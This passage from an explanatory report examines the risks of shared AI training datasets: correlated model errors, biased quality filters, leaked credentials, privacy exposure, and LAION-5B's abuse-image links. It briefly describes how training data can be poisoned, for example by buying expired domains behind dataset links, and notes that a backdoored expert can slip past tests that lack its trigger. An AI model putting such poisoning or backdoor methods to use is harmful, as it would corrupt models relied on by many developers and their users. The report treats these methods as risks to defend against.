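If the news publisher withdraws, the coordinator deletes the publisher's expert and the router divides the weight between the other two, giving them about 0.71 and 0.29. The model doesn't need retraining, because the publisher's articles never affected the rest of it.

Shi and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Combining the public model with the separately trained experts improved the average score by 41% over the public model alone, and outperformed earlier ways of merging models by about 10%. However, the team used stand-ins for private datasets, so it hasn't shown that real competitors would take part. Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls the model, because once it publishes the weights, other people can keep using the old version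 with the expert in it.

The coordinator receives a trained expert without seeing the data it was trained on, so it can't check labels or provenance. But it can test the model with and without each expert, which makes a fault easier to trace than in a federated average. A backdoor would pass this test unless the tester used the trigger by chance. An expert may also reveal text it has memorised, so a contributor with very sensitive records needs further privacy protection during training, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

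### Restricted access to dangerous data

Some data is dangerous because of what a model could learn from it. The experiments with viral proteins showed that a developer's filter offers little protection if anyone can download the data it removed.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a policy article in *Science*, proposes controlling access to biological data at its source. It sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data that links changes in a virus to dangerous traits, such as spreading more easily between people. Approved researchers could work with this data in a secure computing environment without taking a copy away.

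These controls would be most useful for new experimental results, since nobody can take back sequences that people have already downloaded. They would also have to cover some models, because a model trained on restricted data can pass on what it learned. Researchers who study outbreaks have a strong objection, because they often need data within days and an approval process could delay them. Fast approval for known laboratories would reduce the delay, but a new group in a poorer country might still struggle to get access.

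Fewer people read restricted data than open data, so errors may go unnoticed for longer. But the people who have access can examine every record, which no outsider can do in a federation. The facility could pay an independent team to recheck a sample of measurements and publish the error rate without publishing the data.

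## What risks does a shared dataset create?

Whichever way developers share data, several models learn from the same records. Those models may fail the same people, and a fault in the data can reach every developer that uses it. Whoever selects the data also decides for all of those developers which texts are good enough to keep.

### When every system fails the same person

Suppose two banks each use an automated system that rejects 10% of loan applicants. If the systems' decisions are unrelated, the second rejects 10% of the people the first one rejected, so 1% of applicants can't borrow from either bank. If the systems are identical, 10% of applicants can't borrow from either bank.

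| How alike the systems are | Two rejections | One rejection | No rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Partly alike | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization, meaning that different systems fail the same people. They measure it as

share of people every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

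If two banks each reject 10 of the same 100 applicants, the number rejected by both is 1 when their systems are unrelated, 4 when they are partly alike and 10 when they are identical. Testing each bank's system separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still rejects 10%. The total number of rejections also stays the same, but they fall on fewer people, which is worse if someone can cope with one rejection but not two.

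To test whether shared training data has this effect, Bommasani's team used three datasets common in fairness research. With US census records, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another how their income compared with the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. A wrong prediction counted as a failure. In one version of the experiment, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from the records of different people, drawn at random from the same population.

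Across four types of model, training on the same records generally led to more homogenization than training on different samples, although average error rates were nearly the same. The gap closed as the samples grew, because large random samples of one population are much alike. Developers that crawl the web separately may therefore gain less independence than they expect. Homogenization was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could have missed it.

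Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results. In one test, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch on the photographs failed on the same people more often than models adapted from CLIP, a foundation model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of that dataset, while CLIP's much larger training set protected the others from doing so. If so, sharing the photographs partly explains why the models trained from scratch had more failures in common. In tests on text, the amount of homogenization depended on how the team adapted the model.

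### Language models that make the same mistakes

More recent studies have measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, as published on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong option, as were accurate models from different companies.

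*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote included weaker models, so it might have scored below the best model even if the models hadn't shared errors.

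*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This greatly reduces the value of asking several models. If *k* forecasters have equally large errors that average out to zero, with a correlation of *r* between each pair, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

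(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

Averaging three forecasts removes only about 15% of the squared error when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% when the correlation is 0.2.

None of these figures measures how much of the agreement comes from shared training data. Kim and colleagues tested the effects of company, architecture, size and accuracy, but not of training data, which few companies disclose. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others and would mislead even models with no training data in common.

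When models make the same mistakes, safety can suffer because developers often use one model to check another. When Kim's team used a model to judge other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a language model labels a shared dataset, a second model may therefore miss many of the labeling errors.

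### Whether similar decisions are always worse

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which language models ranked real résumés and each firm interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have gotten none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates for every firm.

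The results changed when each applicant could accept only one job. When all firms used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the top candidates had several offers to choose from. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person only about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. People without time to send out dozens of applications were therefore at less of a disadvantage when firms shared a model.

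Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of excluding people from every opportunity. They also warn against relying on the analogy to farming, where a single crop can fail all at once. Their doubts are reasonable for jobs and loans, where places are limited and somebody has to miss out. But the number of safety failures isn't fixed, so if every chatbot misses the same sign that a user is suicidal, no one else benefits.

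### Getting different models from the same data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether one dataset can produce several models that seldom all fail on the same person. The answer depends on why the models fail. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a model may fail on someone by chance. Training again with new random choices may then produce a model that doesn't fail on that person.

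They prove that this works well for a replicable method, one that usually produces the same model from different samples if the random choices stay the same. A model's mistakes then depend mostly on those random choices. Each developer can make new ones, so their models need not make the same mistakes.

Retraining doesn't help when the data itself is missing something. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with an unusual work history. The chance that a random sample of *m* records contains none of them is

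(1 − 0.001)^*m*.

A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the group is missing, every model trained on the sample may reject the group's members, no matter how often developers retrain on it. The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but missing cases probably cause similar problems in language models.

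Models trained on the same dataset may fail in similar ways. The usual reply is that developers can combine a common core with their own sources. By this reasoning, those sources help most if they cover people or situations that the core lacks, and much less if they are another sample of the same web pages.

### Faults that every user inherits

The best-known example of an inherited fault is in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned image links that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so someone checking a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Thiel found them partly by matching digital fingerprints of the images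 against databases of known abuse material.

Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public, which is a fair argument for open data. A company that collected similar images in private might have had the same problem without outsiders learning of it. But LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months by then, and developers had already trained models on it. Public access makes review possible, but someone still has to do it, and reviewing LAION-5B required specialist tools and legal care.

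Leaked passwords and access keys are a more common fault. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. Truffle Security made the count itself and sells tools for finding such leaks. Many of the credentials probably give access to little of value. The database logins, for instance, mostly led to tutorials and hobby projects.

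When people copy a popular dataset, they also spread its mistakes. One of the leaked keys, for example, belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code with the key in it into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in a public collection of a million chats. Other people's copies of that collection then spread the key about 18 times.

### A more attractive target

A shared dataset is also a more attractive target for sabotage, because poisoning it once can affect every developer that uses it. A few hundred poisoned documents may be enough. Ayrey reports finding 237 credentials that allow changes to material on Hugging Face. An attacker with one of these might be able to alter a dataset or model in its owner's name, so checking who published it would not reveal the tampering.

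When a dataset is a collection of links, the content behind a link can change after the curator has checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses and replace the images there. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION collection, or about 40,000 images. A curator can publish a fingerprint of each image so that users can detect changes, but users who check fingerprints will also reject images that a website has only resized.

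Sharing also helps with defence, since one thorough check protects every user. One dataset may well be easier to guard properly than twenty separate ones, but a mistake does more harm.

### Who decides what good writing looks like

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier, which was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from ordinary web text. They used their version to score 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers.

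Articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Where local house prices were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

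The scores didn't measure correctness either. News sites with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same. For essays from an English exam, the question a student answered predicted the score far better than the examiner's mark did.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found similar patterns in newer filters in *AboutMe*, which tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. Quality classifiers partly filtered by topic, and several scored news high and the pages of home inspectors and estate agents low. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, although another program had already judged all the pages to be probably English. Such programs often made mistakes on bilingual pages and pages with foreign names. But the team found no significant link between a country's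 wealth and the scores of its pages. Contrary to the team's expectations, the filters generally favoured individuals' pages over those of organisations.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American English than the English typical of white Americans. This result needs some caution because a program identified the dialect. When native speakers checked the texts from another web collection that the program had scored highest for the dialect, they found features of it in only 23% to 31%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a filter might reasonably remove.

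Writing style alone can change the quality score a classifier gives a document. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Three classifiers that score text for educational value all gave the new versions higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or lower to passing a common threshold of 3. Some may have deserved the higher score because they were clearer. But a propagandist could rewrite text the same way and test it in advance on the published classifier.

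If every developer trains on a dataset selected by one classifier, the writers it excludes will be missing from every model's training data. One developer's odd preferences do limited damage when other developers have different ones. These biases aren't inevitable. Longer articles scored higher in the school-newspaper study, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that learned from different examples and scored shorter texts higher. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones did as well in other languages as classifiers built for those languages, without adding a bias towards English.

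Curators can also let developers do their own filtering. RedPajama-v2, a large public web collection, includes quality measurements for its documents, so each developer can choose its own cut-off. This preserves more variety than deleting every page below a single cut-off, as long as developers don't all choose the same one.

### Privacy and careless users

Collecting public material in one place can harm people who never expected a wide audience. In 2024, Human Rights Watch checked less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some from family blogs and little-watched videos. The photographs were already online, but the dataset made them easier to find and gave developers a reason to copy them.

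Leaks can also expose people who aren't in the dataset. Ayrey says one credential gave access to personal information on 3.7% of the world's population, by the company's estimate. The company has not yet published the details behind the estimate.

Good curation also helps developers who ignore safety. With a dataset such as FineWeb-Edu, a group with a small budget and no safety staff can build a more capable model than it could from raw web pages. If the dataset has an open licence, the curator cannot stop such a group from using it.

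The risk of attackers misusing a shared dataset of general text is probably small compared with the risk from open-weight models, which give them a finished product. The risk is larger for a specialised collection, such as one on virology, because the material is already sorted, which saves an attacker much of the work. Such collections may need restricted access.

Curators can also include examples of good conduct in the standard version of a dataset. Developers who take no care over safety are likely to use that version unchanged, so their models would be trained on examples they would never have added themselves. A developer who wants a harmful model can still remove them.

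### What a corrected version can't fix

LAION withdrew its dataset after Thiel's Stanford report and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It used lists from child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from that report. Developers who start with the new version benefit immediately, but the lists covered only material the organisations already knew about.

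Publishing a corrected dataset can help people who are looking for harmful material, since anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and see what the curator removed. Removing a lot of harmless material at the same time makes the comparison less useful, but the dataset also loses some good data.

Correcting a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it in August 2024, eight months after the report. By then, people had made many copies and built other models from it. Retraining from scratch on clean data would produce a new model without the influence of the bad images, but it wouldn't fix those copies. Unlearning takes less computation than retraining, but attackers can often reverse it.

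Leaked credentials are easier to deal with than photographs, false facts or backdoors, because the owner can cancel a key and make every copy useless, including any that a model has memorised. For the other problems, a curator who records who downloaded each version can warn them, but the developers decide whether to retrain, and those who were least careful to begin with are the least likely to do it.
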